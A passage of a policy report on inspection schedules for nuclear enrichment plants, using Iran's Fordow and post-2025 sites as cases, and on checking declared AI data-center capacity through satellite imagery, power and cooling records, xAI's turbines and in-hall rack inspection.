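Iran rejected the complaint. World Nuclear News' *Four nations call on Iran to comply with its obligations* (2023) reports that Iranian spokesman Nasser Kanaani said the IAEA had received the necessary notifications in November. Iran had updated its questionnaire that month, but the update described a different connection. Iran would hardly have needed to supply another update on January 25 if the November one had covered the January arrangement.

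The agency objected to the lack of notice and did not say that the new arrangement was forbidden. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) also reported uranium particles at Fordow whose enrichment did not match the declared level. The agency has used uranium particles since 1996 to look for undeclared enrichment. These particles can remain after an operator restores the pipes, so inspectors have a second chance to detect a temporary change.

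### Four kinds of visit

Inspectors can check a plant's design on several kinds of visit, which differ mainly in who determines the date.

| Visit | What determines the date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly re-verification | The plant's annual stocktaking | The operator can prepare for it |
| Visit after a declared change | The operator's updated questionnaire | An undeclared change does not trigger it |
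| Short-notice random inspection | A random choice by the inspectorate | The operator still gets some warning |
| Limited-frequency unannounced access | The inspectorate, within an agreed limit | The limit may leave long gaps |

Countries with centrifuge technology negotiated the last of these with the IAEA and Euratom in the early 1980s so that inspectors could check the cascade halls without learning how to build centrifuges. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* explains that inspectors use this access to look for changed cascade configurations, extra valves and new points for withdrawing gas. Plant operators can set up inspection routes that hide sensitive parts but leave the relevant pipes visible.

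The guide describes a typical schedule as one annual stocktaking, with monthly interim inspections, random unannounced inspections several times a year, or both. Random visits can also reduce the total number of inspection days if the operator uses a "mailbox", a secure record to which it regularly adds material data that it cannot later alter. Because the operator must make each entry before it knows whether inspectors will come, a surprise visit tests whether the entries are honest. An operator could record its pipe connections in the same way. An inspector who found a connection that differed from the latest entry would then have clear evidence of an undeclared change.

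The IAEA cannot give every plant the same attention. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how staff estimate the time a state would need to obtain material for a weapon by each possible route. They classify a route as near-term if it would take two years or less, and long-term if it would take five or more. Inspectors check shorter routes and more sensitive materials more often, so they usually visit an enrichment plant more often than a store of natural uranium.

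The IAEA's headline figures for field verifications combine DIV visits with inspections and complementary access (short-notice visits, mostly under the Additional Protocol), so they do not show how many visits a year are for DIV. The agency reported 3,136 field verifications at 1,367 facilities and other locations for 2023, and the total was still nearly 3,000 in 2025. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, 183 of that year's 3,011 field verifications were complementary accesses, which leaves 2,828 inspections and DIV visits combined.

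The averages hide large differences between countries. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019* reports 432 inspections in Iran in 2019, more than one a day.

### The chance of catching a temporary change

Suppose an operator changes a plant for 60 days and then restores it. If inspectors come once that year, on a day chosen at random, the chance that they come during the change is

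60 / 365 = 16 percent

If they come at random times, at an average rate of r visits a year, they should make rd visits on average during a change that lasts d years. To find the chance that they make none, divide the change into n short intervals, each with a chance of rd/n of containing a visit. The chance that every interval is free of visits is (1 − rd/n)^n, which approaches e^(−rd) as the intervals get shorter. The chance of at least one visit is therefore

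1 − e^(−rd)

For a 95 percent chance, e^(−rd) has to equal 0.05, so rd has to be about 3. A 60-day change lasts 0.164 years, and 3 / 0.164 is about 18 visits a year. Shorter changes require many more:

| Length of the change | Chance with one visit on a random day | Random visits a year for a 50 percent chance | Random visits a year for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 49 percent | 1.4 | 6 |
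| 60 days | 16 percent | 4.2 | 18 |
| 30 days | 8 percent | 8.4 | 36 |
| 5 days | 1.4 percent | 51 | 219 |
| 1 day | 0.3 percent | 253 | 1,093 |

The change at Fordow had lasted five days when inspectors found it. To be 95 percent sure of catching a change that short, they would need to visit about four times a week. For a one-day change they would need three visits a day, so it would make more sense to station an inspector at the plant or install cameras. Operators may resist that too. In June 2022, at Iran's request, the IAEA removed 27 cameras and other monitoring equipment installed under the 2015 nuclear deal (IAEA, 2023).

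The rate r should include only visits on which inspectors check the feature in question. An inspector who weighs cylinders and never enters the cascade hall will not see a new pipe there. Imperfect recognition also raises the number of visits needed, as it does when inspectors open racks. If inspectors have an independent 80 percent chance of recognizing the change on each visit, they need 23 visits a year instead of 18.

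Eighteen visits a year is a lot for an agency of the IAEA's size. Its inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023, or about 4.6 days per verification. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020) defines these days to include travel and rest. At that average, 18 visits to a single plant would take more than 80 days in the field. Visiting all 1,367 locations that often would require almost 25,000 visits a year, about eight times the current total.

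### What game theory adds

The formula assumes that the operator's timing is independent of the inspectors' schedule. In practice, each side tries to anticipate the other. Mathematicians have studied such "inspection games" since the early 1960s, originally for arms control.

In a simple version, the operator needs 60 consecutive days in a year and the inspectorate has one visit. The operator can divide the first 360 days into six blocks and pick one at random, which gives the inspectors at most a one-in-six chance of catching the change, whatever day they choose. The inspectors can guarantee that chance by choosing at random among days 60, 120, 180, 240, 300 and 360, because any 60-day stretch of the year contains exactly one of these days. If both sides play their best, the chance of detection is therefore one in six, or 17 percent, but it drops to zero if the operator knows the date of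 the visit.

Six visits at fixed 60-day intervals would catch every 60-day change, while 18 random visits would miss one in twenty. But an operator who knows the fixed schedule can avoid detection every time by starting the day after a visit and finishing in 59 days. If the visits are random, shortening the change by a day makes almost no difference to the chance of detection.

The operator can also learn from past visits. Suppose inspectors come once in every 60-day block, on a random day. If they come on day 6, the operator knows they will not return before day 61. If it then makes a change that lasts from day 7 to day 66, the inspectors have only a 10 percent chance of catching it, because their next visit would have to fall in the first six days of the next block. A patient operator could wait for an early visit like this one before making the change.

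A daily lottery avoids the problem. If the inspectorate visits each day with a probability of one in 20, it will make about 18 visits a year, and the operator will be unable to predict the next visit from past ones. Whenever the operator starts a 60-day change, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.95^60, or 95 percent. However, the schedule is awkward for the staff, since visits will sometimes fall on consecutive days and sometimes be more than two months apart.

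Randomizing visits is less useful against permanent changes. Suppose inspectors can make one extra visit between yearly stocktakings, and either kind of inspection is certain to reveal such a change. The operator wants to keep the change secret for as long as possible. It can start at the beginning of the year and keep the secret until the extra visit, or start immediately after that visit and keep the secret until the stocktaking. The two periods add up to a year, so by choosing the one that is longer on average, the operator can get at least six months on average, however the inspectors randomize. The inspectors could do just as well by always coming at midyear.

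Random visits are most useful when the operator could undo a change before a scheduled inspection. They suit an enrichment plant whose pipes are easy to reconnect, but are less useful for detecting a new building, which is hard to remove. The IAEA's 2025 report on strengthening safeguards calls better randomization, along with advanced technology, "key" to effective and efficient safeguards.

### How much warning is too much

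If an operator can undo a change within the notice period, inspectors will never catch it on announced visits, however often they come. The notice period effectively starts when the operator first learns of the visit and ends when inspectors reach the equipment. A visa application, a hotel booking or a long wait at the gate can therefore give the operator notice of an inspection that was meant to be unannounced.

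For complementary access, the IAEA gives 24 hours' notice, and in some cases as little as two. If an operator needs six hours to restore a set of pipes, it can do so before a visit with 24 hours' notice but not before one with two. Removing a large tank might take weeks, so inspectors could announce a visit well in advance and still find it. Before agreeing to a notice period, an inspectorate should find out how quickly the operator could undo each change that matters. Some changes to computers take only minutes to undo, so even two hours' notice would be too long to catch them.

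### Iran after June 2025

Inspectors have not returned to the Iranian nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in early July, and the inspectors had to leave the country, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. They resumed work at the Bushehr power plant in late August (IAEA, 2026). By November 2025, the IAEA had carried out inspections and DIVs at many of the facilities the attacks had not affected (IAEA, 2025).

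Another war began in February 2026, and nuclear facilities were among the targets (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). An interim accord between the United States and Iran in June seemed to offer a way to resume inspections. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the accord required them, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to allow them (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). In November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

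At the bombed plants, r has been zero for nearly 18 months, so inspectors have had no chance of catching a temporary change on site. Satellite images can still show new roads and buildings, but not how Iran has connected centrifuges underground.

The old baselines of these plants have also lost much of their value, because they describe walls, pipes and machines that bombs may have destroyed. A comparison with the old drawings or photographs would show many differences, and Iran could hide a deliberate change among the damage and repairs. Inspectors have no baseline for the enrichment plant in Isfahan, which they have never visited.

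The undamaged plants are easier to verify, because inspectors can compare them with earlier records. However, the IAEA (2025) said it would continue to give advance notice of inspections and DIVs there. These visits can reveal lasting changes, but an operator who had altered something like the Fordow connections might have time to restore them before inspectors arrived.

To rebuild the baselines, the agency first needs new information from Iran. Grossi has asked for updated questionnaires for the affected plants and a special report on Iran's enriched uranium. In September 2025, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections and notifications at all declared facilities. Two months later, the agency reminded Iran that its report on the affected plants was due "without delay" (IAEA, 2026).

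Grossi told reporters in June 2026 that if Iran lets inspectors return, they will first check whether the seals on previously inspected material are intact and whether any material is missing. Before the 2025 attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, or about ten significant quantities. Iran has not told the agency how much survived or where it is. A broken seal would be hard to interpret, since an explosion could have broken it.

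Inspectors would then have to treat each damaged plant much like a new one, with a fresh DIE, DIV and baseline. In the meantime, they could put seals and cameras on whatever Iran might move or restart. Parts of some plants may be unsafe to enter or buried under rubble, so the new baseline could have gaps for years.

A new baseline would not explain how the plant reached its present state. If inspectors find fewer centrifuges at Fordow than they last counted, they will have to work out whether the bombs destroyed the missing machines or Iran moved them. They could look for wreckage and ask for Iran's records, but if the machines are under collapsed rock, the inspectors may never account for all of them.

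## Checking a data center from outside: power supply and cooling

An inspectorate for data centers could supplement its visits with checks from outside. Every added rack uses electricity and gives off heat, so a large expansion usually requires more power and cooling equipment in the yard or on the roof. Satellites can photograph that equipment at any time without the operator's permission.

### What overhead images show

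An image's resolution is the length of ground that each pixel covers. At 50 cm, a 10-meter truck is 20 pixels long. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is a detailed guide to what analysts can recognize at sites of 50–100 MW or more:

| Equipment | Appearance from above | Resolution needed |
|---|---|---|
| Main hall | The largest building, often with a flat, pale roof | 50 cm |
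| Substation | An open lot with steel frames, metal bars and box-shaped transformers | 50 cm |
| Gas turbines | Large units in rows, with round exhaust stacks | 50 cm |
| Backup generators | Rows of thin rectangles near the hall, without fans | 50 cm |
| Cooling towers | Rectangular blocks with large circular fans | 50 cm |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with a grid of small fans | Better than 30 cm to make out the fans |
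| Water-cooled chillers | Usually indoors | Not visible |

Data center designs vary a lot between companies and countries. A hall-sized building with only trucks around it is probably a warehouse, and a substation beside a data center may supply power to the neighbors instead.

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of 10 meters, which is enough to notice a new building, but a 30-meter gas turbine would be only three pixels long. A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. The Federation of American Scientists considers that prohibitive for many users, but an inspectorate could afford it more easily. At $2,000 an image, monthly pictures of one site would cost $24,000 a year, though clouds would spoil some of them.

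Ordinary images show the equipment on the site but rarely whether it is running. Thermal images can show this because running equipment is hot. Most useful thermal images so far have come from planes and drones, but HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. That should be enough to tell a hot row of turbines from a cold one.

### A building behind schedule in Ajman

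In October 2024, the data-center builder Khazna announced a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with 20 halls of 5 MW each, and said that work had begun. A free satellite image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and disturbed ground, which supports the company's claim.

Khazna's next claim, on April 21, 2025, was that the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and part of the main building's foundation was still bare in late August. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that the announcement was premature, though it allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had originally expected the site to operate by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

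The images could not show what Khazna would install inside. They may still help, because a building's foundations are visible until the roof goes on and can show how many rows of racks the builders are planning. At Rokkasho, inspectors had to see the plant's cells before the builders closed them. Inspectors who arrive late at a data center have a better chance of checking what has been covered, because a satellite company may have an archived image from before the roof went on.

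For re-verification, the Ajman images are most relevant to detecting a new hall. Construction there took many months, so even a few images a year would have shown it. A finished site changes less on the outside, and the Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images better suited to following construction than operations.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, uses cooling equipment to estimate how much power a data center can use. Analysts identify and count the chillers or cooling towers in an image. A model then estimates cooling capacity from the number and type of units, and uses it to estimate the power of the whole site. For values that can't be seen in an image, such as fan speed, the model uses assumptions based on industry standards and equipment specifications.

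Epoch AI also publishes annotated images of Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. It belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch AI's estimates for the site range from about 200 to 500 MW, while its published expected capacity is 300 MW. The true figure could therefore be a third below the expected capacity or two-thirds above it and still be within the range.

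The example building shows where such a wide range can come from. Suppose that it has 30 air-cooled chillers, each with 16 fans that are 0.9 meters across, or 480 fans in all. The heat that the chillers can remove from the hall, in kilowatts, is roughly

Q = N × A × v × 1.2 × ΔT × 0.8

Here N is the number of fans, A the area of each in square meters, v the speed of the air in meters per second, and ΔT the number of degrees by which the air warms up. The 1.2 is the heat, in kilojoules, that warms a cubic meter of air by one degree. The 0.8 allows for the chillers' own compressors, which in this example produce a fifth of the heat that the fans blow away. If the air moves at 8 meters per second and warms by 10 degrees,

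Q = 480 × 0.636 × 8 × 1.2 × 10 × 0.8 ≈ 23,400 kW

or 23.4 MW. Chillers, pumps and electrical losses might add 30 percent to the power that the computers use, so the whole site could draw about 30 MW.

These values are plausible choices for the example, not Epoch AI's own. An analyst can count the fans and measure their diameter, but has to guess the air speed and how much the air warms. If the speed is between 6 and 10 meters per second and the air warms by 8 to 12 degrees, the cooling capacity is between 14 and 35 MW. The highest value is two and a half times the lowest, as in the estimates for Colossus.

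An estimate this rough would reveal that an owner who declared 20 MW had built 60, but it could not distinguish 20 MW from 25. The method is much better at detecting changes. If a later image shows 33 chillers of the same model instead of 30, cooling capacity has grown by 10 percent whatever the fan speed, because the unknown values are the same before and after. An inspectorate would have good reason to ask what the three new chillers are for, since they could cool about 19 more racks, or between 11 and 28 across the full range of fan speeds and temperatures.

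### Signs of a larger power feed

An operator has to ask the utility for a larger grid connection, which usually creates records before construction starts. In May 2025, the Memphis utility announced that it had discussed up to 1.1 gigawatts of grid power with xAI for a second data center, Colossus 2, although xAI had not yet made a final request. An inspectorate with access to utility records could learn of such plans even if the operator failed to give notice.

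Once construction begins, the new equipment is often visible, because transformers are large and each new line or transformer needs its own switchgear. In an open-air substation, an analyst can count the transformers and connections and compare the totals with those in an earlier image. In July 2024, the utility serving the original Colossus site published a map showing an 8 MW substation and the location of a future 150 MW substation. An image from October 2025 shows a third substation about as large as the 150 MW one, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred another 150 MW of capacity. That matched the utility's announcement that xAI had requested 150 MW more.

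The estimate depended on the utility's figure for the second substation because the image showed only relative size. It was also slightly off for that substation, which was supplying 142 MW when the utility reported on it. An inspectorate would do better to read the transformers' rating plates during a visit and use satellite images to check that nobody has added or replaced any.

The last sign is the metered load. Suppose the example building draws 26 MW from the grid at full load: 20 MW for the computers, 5 MW for the chillers and 1 MW for everything else. Ten more racks would use 1.25 MW, and cooling them would take another 0.3 MW, so the reading would rise by about 6 percent.

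That should be easy to measure, but changes in the weather can hide it. If the chillers need 3 MW in winter and 7 MW in summer, the 4 MW seasonal difference is more than twice the effect of the ten racks. Inspectors would have to compare days with similar temperatures, or meter the computers separately from the cooling.

A light workload also leaves room for undeclared racks. If the declared racks use only 16 of their 20 MW on average, the operator could add 32 racks at full power and still average 20 MW. Inspectors would see the load rise by a quarter, but the operator could attribute the rise to more business.

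A grid meter also misses electricity that does not come from the grid. xAI has used large amounts of such electricity, and the disputes that followed are the closest anyone has come to comparing overhead images of a data center with a declared limit for it.

### xAI's gas turbines

Gas turbines can power a data center while its owner waits for a grid connection. In the United States, they may need air-pollution permits, which specify which turbines they cover. Anyone with an overhead image can compare the number of turbines on the ground with the number in the permit.

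In January 2025, an xAI affiliate applied to run 15 turbines at Colossus in Memphis, according to the *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) from the NAACP, a US civil rights organization. Photographs taken from a plane that spring showed 35 turbines. Floodlight reported in *A different set of rules* that thermal images released in April showed more than 30 running.

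The Federation of American Scientists dates xAI's first permits to 2024 and calls the extra turbines a clear violation. County officials maintained that the turbines needed no permit, but in July 2025 the county issued one for 15 turbines. xAI removed the others, and an image from October shows only 12.

By then xAI was building a larger gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2, about a mile away across the state line. In July 2025 the company told the state's environmental regulator that it planned to bring in temporary turbines, but did not say how many. Four days later, the regulator replied that they were exempt from permits. xAI began installing them on August 1, and outside observers followed the work from above:

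| Date | Method | Turbines on site | Turbines running |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2025 | Photographs and thermal images from a plane | 18 | At least 9 |
| Late January 2026 | Thermal images from a drone | 27 | 15 |
| February 9, 2026 | Satellite image | At least 27 | Not measured |
| March 3, 2026 | Satellite image | 27 | Not measured |
| April 14, 2026 | Satellite image | 33 | Not measured |

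The first four counts match what xAI's consultant had told the regulator (18 turbines in September and 27 in December), so the images did not show that xAI had given the state false numbers. They were valuable to people outside the government because, according to the NAACP, neither xAI nor the regulator had publicly announced the plant.

The thermal counts are harder to use. The consultant said in December that the first 18 turbines were operational, yet the October images show only about half of them running. A thermal image records one moment, so the operator can run at least as many turbines as appear hot, and possibly many more.

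The 27 turbines could generate at least 495 MW. The consultant at one point gave the smaller model's output as 16.5 MW, enough to run about 100 racks of the example building and their cooling. Overlooking even one turbine could therefore mean missing a large expansion.

### The legal dispute over Southaven

The NAACP sued xAI and a subsidiary in April 2026. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the law requires a permit before building a large stationary source of pollution, even a temporary one. xAI counters that the turbines are mobile, because each sits on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay for less than 12 months. It also says it relied on the regulator's letter.

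The NAACP describes the trailers as weighing more than 200,000 pounds each and measuring 100 feet long, roughly the length of two semi-trailers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*.

Federal and state regulators disagreed. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restated its view that such turbines need permits, but Mississippi told Floodlight that the EPA's rule left the decision to the states and that the exemption still applied. In March the state issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines at the site, but these were different machines from the ones in dispute. The EPA had still taken no action by April, according to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*, which announced an inquiry by the committee's senior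 Democrat.

In June, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that the executive branch should have primacy in enforcing federal law and claimed that the suit raised national security concerns, according to E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*. The court refused the request on October 19. The department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that the department can end the case (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

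In the latest ruling, on October 30, 2026, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case against xAI and held that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she accepted that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but said the court was not bound by it. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

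Counting the turbines was easier than settling whether they needed approval. Almost exactly a year passed between the first aerial photographs in the table and this ruling, and the plant kept growing in the meantime. It had 57 turbines by June 2026, according to court filings cited in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

A declaration for data centers could avoid part of this argument by defining a power source by what it does. The model clause for the example building requires notice before the owner adds or enlarges a power feed. It should say that this includes any generator able to supply the hall, whether or not it is on wheels, even if it is at another address. Inspectors who looked only at the Colossus 2 site would have missed a power plant a mile away.

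### What can stay hidden

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing infrastructure, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power. It is hard to tell from an image how many chips a building contains, which chips they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still confirm construction and visible equipment without relying on the owner, and support broad estimates of capacity.

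Both positions seem right, and they conflict less than they appear to. The range of 200 to 500 MW for Colossus supports Heim and Pilz's doubts about measuring power. But an inspectorate with a verified baseline mainly needs to know whether the equipment outside has changed, which images show well, rather than estimate everything from an image. Images would not reveal new chips that deliver more computation for the same power.

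Some equipment can't be seen from outside. Substations may be indoors in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and cables to the hall may run underground in any country. Some Amazon data centers show no clear signs of their cooling equipment. At a declared site, inspectors can record the indoor equipment when they visit, but they have to come back to see whether it has changed.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 MW but might miss smaller ones. They base this mostly on cooling. A 10 MW data center fits into about 2,000 square meters and usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rare on such a small building. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A 1 MW data center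 is more likely to use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A 0.1 MW data center fits into a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

The evidence for the 10 MW figure is limited to a single test of software that classifies satellite images. The software found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort, or an intelligence agency's methods, might find smaller sites. They also warn that a state might conceal a data center well above 10 MW if it actively tried.

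Electricity records have a similar weakness, because smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads day and night, as data centers do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 US cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A utility can easily notice a steady 10 MW load, but the load does not prove that the customer is running AI.

The test measured how well software can find data centers at unknown locations. Re-verification starts from a known address and a baseline, so analysts may well notice a single new chiller, even one that removes less than 1 MW of heat. The 10 MW figure matters more if the owner puts the extra racks in a different building. The computers in half of the example building's racks, with 5,760 accelerators, would need 10 MW, and a smaller group of racks in an ordinary warehouse might go unnoticed.

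Spare capacity is the most serious limit on outside checks of a declared site, because the owner can use it without adding anything outside. The example building's chillers can remove about 23.4 MW of heat, and the declared racks produce 20 MW. The difference is enough to cool 27 more racks, or 1,944 accelerators, an increase of 17 percent. Owners have an honest reason to install spare chillers, since some will be out of service on the hottest day of the year, but an owner willing to risk having no spares could run them all.

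The same is true of the power supply. If the site has two 30 MW transformers, one of them a backup, the owner could run both at once to power a second hall, just as with a second grid feed. Satellite images would show the same two transformers. The site's electricity use would double, so a trustworthy meter would reveal a second hall at once. But it might not reveal the 27 extra racks if the owner ran all the racks below full power.

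## Checking inside the building: racks, power distribution and cooling

A data center with spare chillers and transformers can add a few dozen racks without a satellite detecting the change, but an inspector in the hall can see them. Each rack needs floor space, several power cables and, in most new AI halls, a supply of coolant. An inspector who knows what those connections look like can trace an addition by following them through the building.

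### The racks of late 2026

The main racks to know are Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 and Vera Rubin NVL72. The GB300 succeeded the GB200 and began shipping in 2025. It holds 72 accelerators in 18 compute trays and has nine switch trays. The Vera Rubin has the same number of accelerators and trays, and server makers began shipping it in the second half of 2026.

Manufacturers roughly agree on how much power a GB300 rack draws. HPE gives 132 kW, with peaks of about 155 kW, and Lenovo gives 135 kW with the same peak. The figures for Vera Rubin vary more. 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell* puts a rack at about 190 to more than 230 kW, Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for 227 kW, and GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows up to 240 kW. Some of the spread may come from the power setting, which the operator can choose. Nvidia says a lower setting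 can let operators fit up to 30 percent more accelerators into the same power budget.

The same halls contain air-cooled racks for storage and networking. Vertiv, an equipment maker that publishes designs for complete halls, allows 14 kW for each of these racks in *AI Reference Design #026* (2025) and 10 kW in *AI Reference Design #027* (2025).

| | Air-cooled support rack | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
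|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | None | 72 | 72 |
| Power | 10–14 kW | 132–135 kW | About 190–240 kW |
| Weight when full | Usually under 1,000 kg | About 1,500 kg | About 1,800 kg |
| Coolant flow, supplied at 45°C | None | 177 liters a minute | Roughly 340 liters a minute |

The last figure is an estimate, scaled up from the GB300's flow in proportion to the heat. Racks need considerably less flow when the water is cooler. At 25°C, Lenovo's rack needs only 59 liters a minute.

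A rack's size is a poor guide to its contents. HPE lists its GB300 rack as 2.50 meters high and Lenovo lists its own as 2.29 meters, but both hold 72 of the same accelerators.

### Following an addition through the hall

A full GB300 rack stands on about 0.64 square meters, so it puts about 2,300 kg on each square meter of floor. A Vera Rubin rack with the same footprint would put about 2,800 kg. Engineers designed many older raised floors for roughly half the load of a GB300 rack. To install either rack on such a floor, the operator may have to add struts or steel plates, which inspectors can see by lifting a floor panel. If the racks stand on a concrete slab, the extra weight may leave no trace.

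HPE's rack has eight power shelves for the conversion to direct current, each with its own thick cable. In Vertiv's designs, these cables run to tap-off boxes on a busway, an enclosed set of metal conductors that carries power along the row. The busways in the later design carry 400 amperes at 415 volts, so the most that one can supply is

√3 × 415 × 400 ≈ 287,000 watts

or 287 kW, enough for only two of the example building's racks. An operator who adds a whole row will therefore need new busways, unless the builders left some unused. The alternative is to run each cable back to a panel of breakers, which is how Nvidia describes the supply to its own GB200 racks.

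Power reaches the busways through cabinets with larger breakers, and the batteries and generators are further upstream. Added racks need the breakers but can run without the batteries and generators. A training run that loses power can restart from the last saved copy of the model, so an operator hiding racks might leave them without backup. Finding no new batteries is therefore only weak evidence that no racks were added.

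Coolant reaches each rack through a pair of hoses from a coolant distribution unit. HPE's unit can remove 1.3 MW of heat and serves at most eight racks, so the example building would have 20 units. Eight racks at 125 kW each produce only 1 MW, so if the pumps could supply enough flow, an operator willing to exceed HPE's limit could connect two more racks to each unit, or 40 more in the building. The chillers outside, however, could cool only 27 of those 40.

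Some liquid-cooled racks also release heat into the room. According to Lenovo, a GB300 rack sends 118 kW of heat to liquid and 18 kW to the air. Sixteen such racks would release nearly 300 kW into the room, about as much as twenty of Vertiv's storage racks, and the operator might need more air-cooling units along the walls. Vera Rubin racks can be entirely liquid-cooled, so they may not leave this sign of a change.

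### Sixteen more racks

Suppose the owner of the example building adds 16 racks without giving notice. The hall now has 176 racks and 12,672 accelerators, 1,152 more than before, and its IT load at full power rises from 20 to 22 MW.

Vertiv's first design has 16 racks at 127 kW each, which almost exactly matches this addition, so it can serve as a parts list. The table compares it with a rough minimum for an owner who accepts having no spares and no backup.

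| Item | Vertiv's design | Rough minimum | Best way to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator racks | 16 | 16 | Scan, photograph or simple count |
| Storage, network and cabling racks | 20 | None, if existing racks have room | Scan or photograph |
| Power cables to the accelerator racks | 128 | 64 | Photographs above and behind the racks |
| Busways, 400 amperes each | 16 | 8, or cables from a panel | Scan of the space above the rows |
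| Power distribution cabinets, 600 kVA each | 8 | 4, or none if existing ones have room | Scan, then open the cabinets to read the breakers |
| Battery-backed supplies | 4 large, 2 small | None | Scan of the electrical rooms |
| Pairs of coolant hoses | 16 | 16 | Photographs behind the racks |
| Coolant distribution units | 4 | None, if existing ones have room | Scan, then read the rating plates |
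| Packaged cooling units | 9 | None, if the chillers have room | Scan indoors, satellite image outdoors |

The minimum of 64 cables assumes four 33 kW shelves per rack, which can just supply 125 kW. (kVA is a measure of electrical capacity close to kilowatts for this kind of equipment.)

An owner with enough spare capacity can do without many of the items on the list. The racks, their cables and their hoses are harder to avoid, so inspectors should concentrate on those. Side by side, the racks would form a row 9.6 meters long. From 10 meters away, a scan like the one by Keitaanniemi and colleagues would place about 100 points across the front of each rack and nearly 400 from top to bottom, so software would be very unlikely to miss the row.

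Inspectors should photograph the cables up close, because a 3 cm cable would have only about five scan points across it at the scanner's distance and may lie in a tray with dozens of others. Neither scans nor photographs are much use for detecting that the operator has replaced a breaker with a more powerful one in the same casing, so someone has to open the cabinet and read the label.

The owner might also keep the number of cabinets the same by replacing 16 storage racks with accelerator racks. A scan might then show almost no change, but the connections would differ. Vertiv's storage racks have two power feeds each and no liquid cooling, while the accelerator racks have eight power feeds and a pair of hoses, so an inspector could catch the substitution by walking behind the row and counting the feeds and hoses.

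That check will become less reliable as halls adopt the Vera Rubin generation. Nvidia also sells liquid-cooled racks of ordinary processors in the same format, so a pair of hoses would no longer show that a cabinet contains accelerators.

### What needs a meter

To measure a rack's electricity use, an inspector has to open the tap-off box and measure the wires separately, or rely on a meter built into the busway. A meter can usually be clamped around a single wire without cutting it. But a clamp around the rack's whole power cable will read close to zero even when the rack is running at full power, because the currents in the cable's wires nearly cancel.

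The coolant offers another way. When water flows through a rack and warms up, the heat it carries away, in kilowatts, is approximately

Q = 0.07 × F × ΔT

where F is the flow in liters per minute and ΔT is the rise in temperature in degrees. The factor is the heat needed to warm one liter of water by one degree, 4.18 kilojoules, divided by 60 seconds. With Lenovo's 118 kW and 59 liters per minute, the water warms by about 29 degrees. At 177 liters per minute it warms by less than 10. In both cases it leaves the rack at about 54°C, which explains why warmer supply water needs so much more flow.

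An inspector can measure the heat carried by the cooling liquid by clamping an ultrasonic flow meter to the outside of a pipe and attaching one thermometer to the supply and another to the return. An added rack is easier to detect on a small loop than on the main pipes. Suppose the measurement is accurate to 3 percent and liquid carries away 90 percent of the heat. The main pipes of the example building would carry 18 MW, so the error would be 540 kW, nearly the heat from five racks. The loop from one coolant distribution unit carries 900 kW from eight racks, so the error would be only 27 kW. A ninth rack would add about 112 kW, well above that error.

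The operator could hide the extra racks from electricity and coolant measurements by switching them off while the measurements are taken. A count or a scan would still find them, because a rack takes up the same space whether or not it is running. Meters are better than counts or scans at detecting that a cabinet declared as storage is drawing ten times the power it should.

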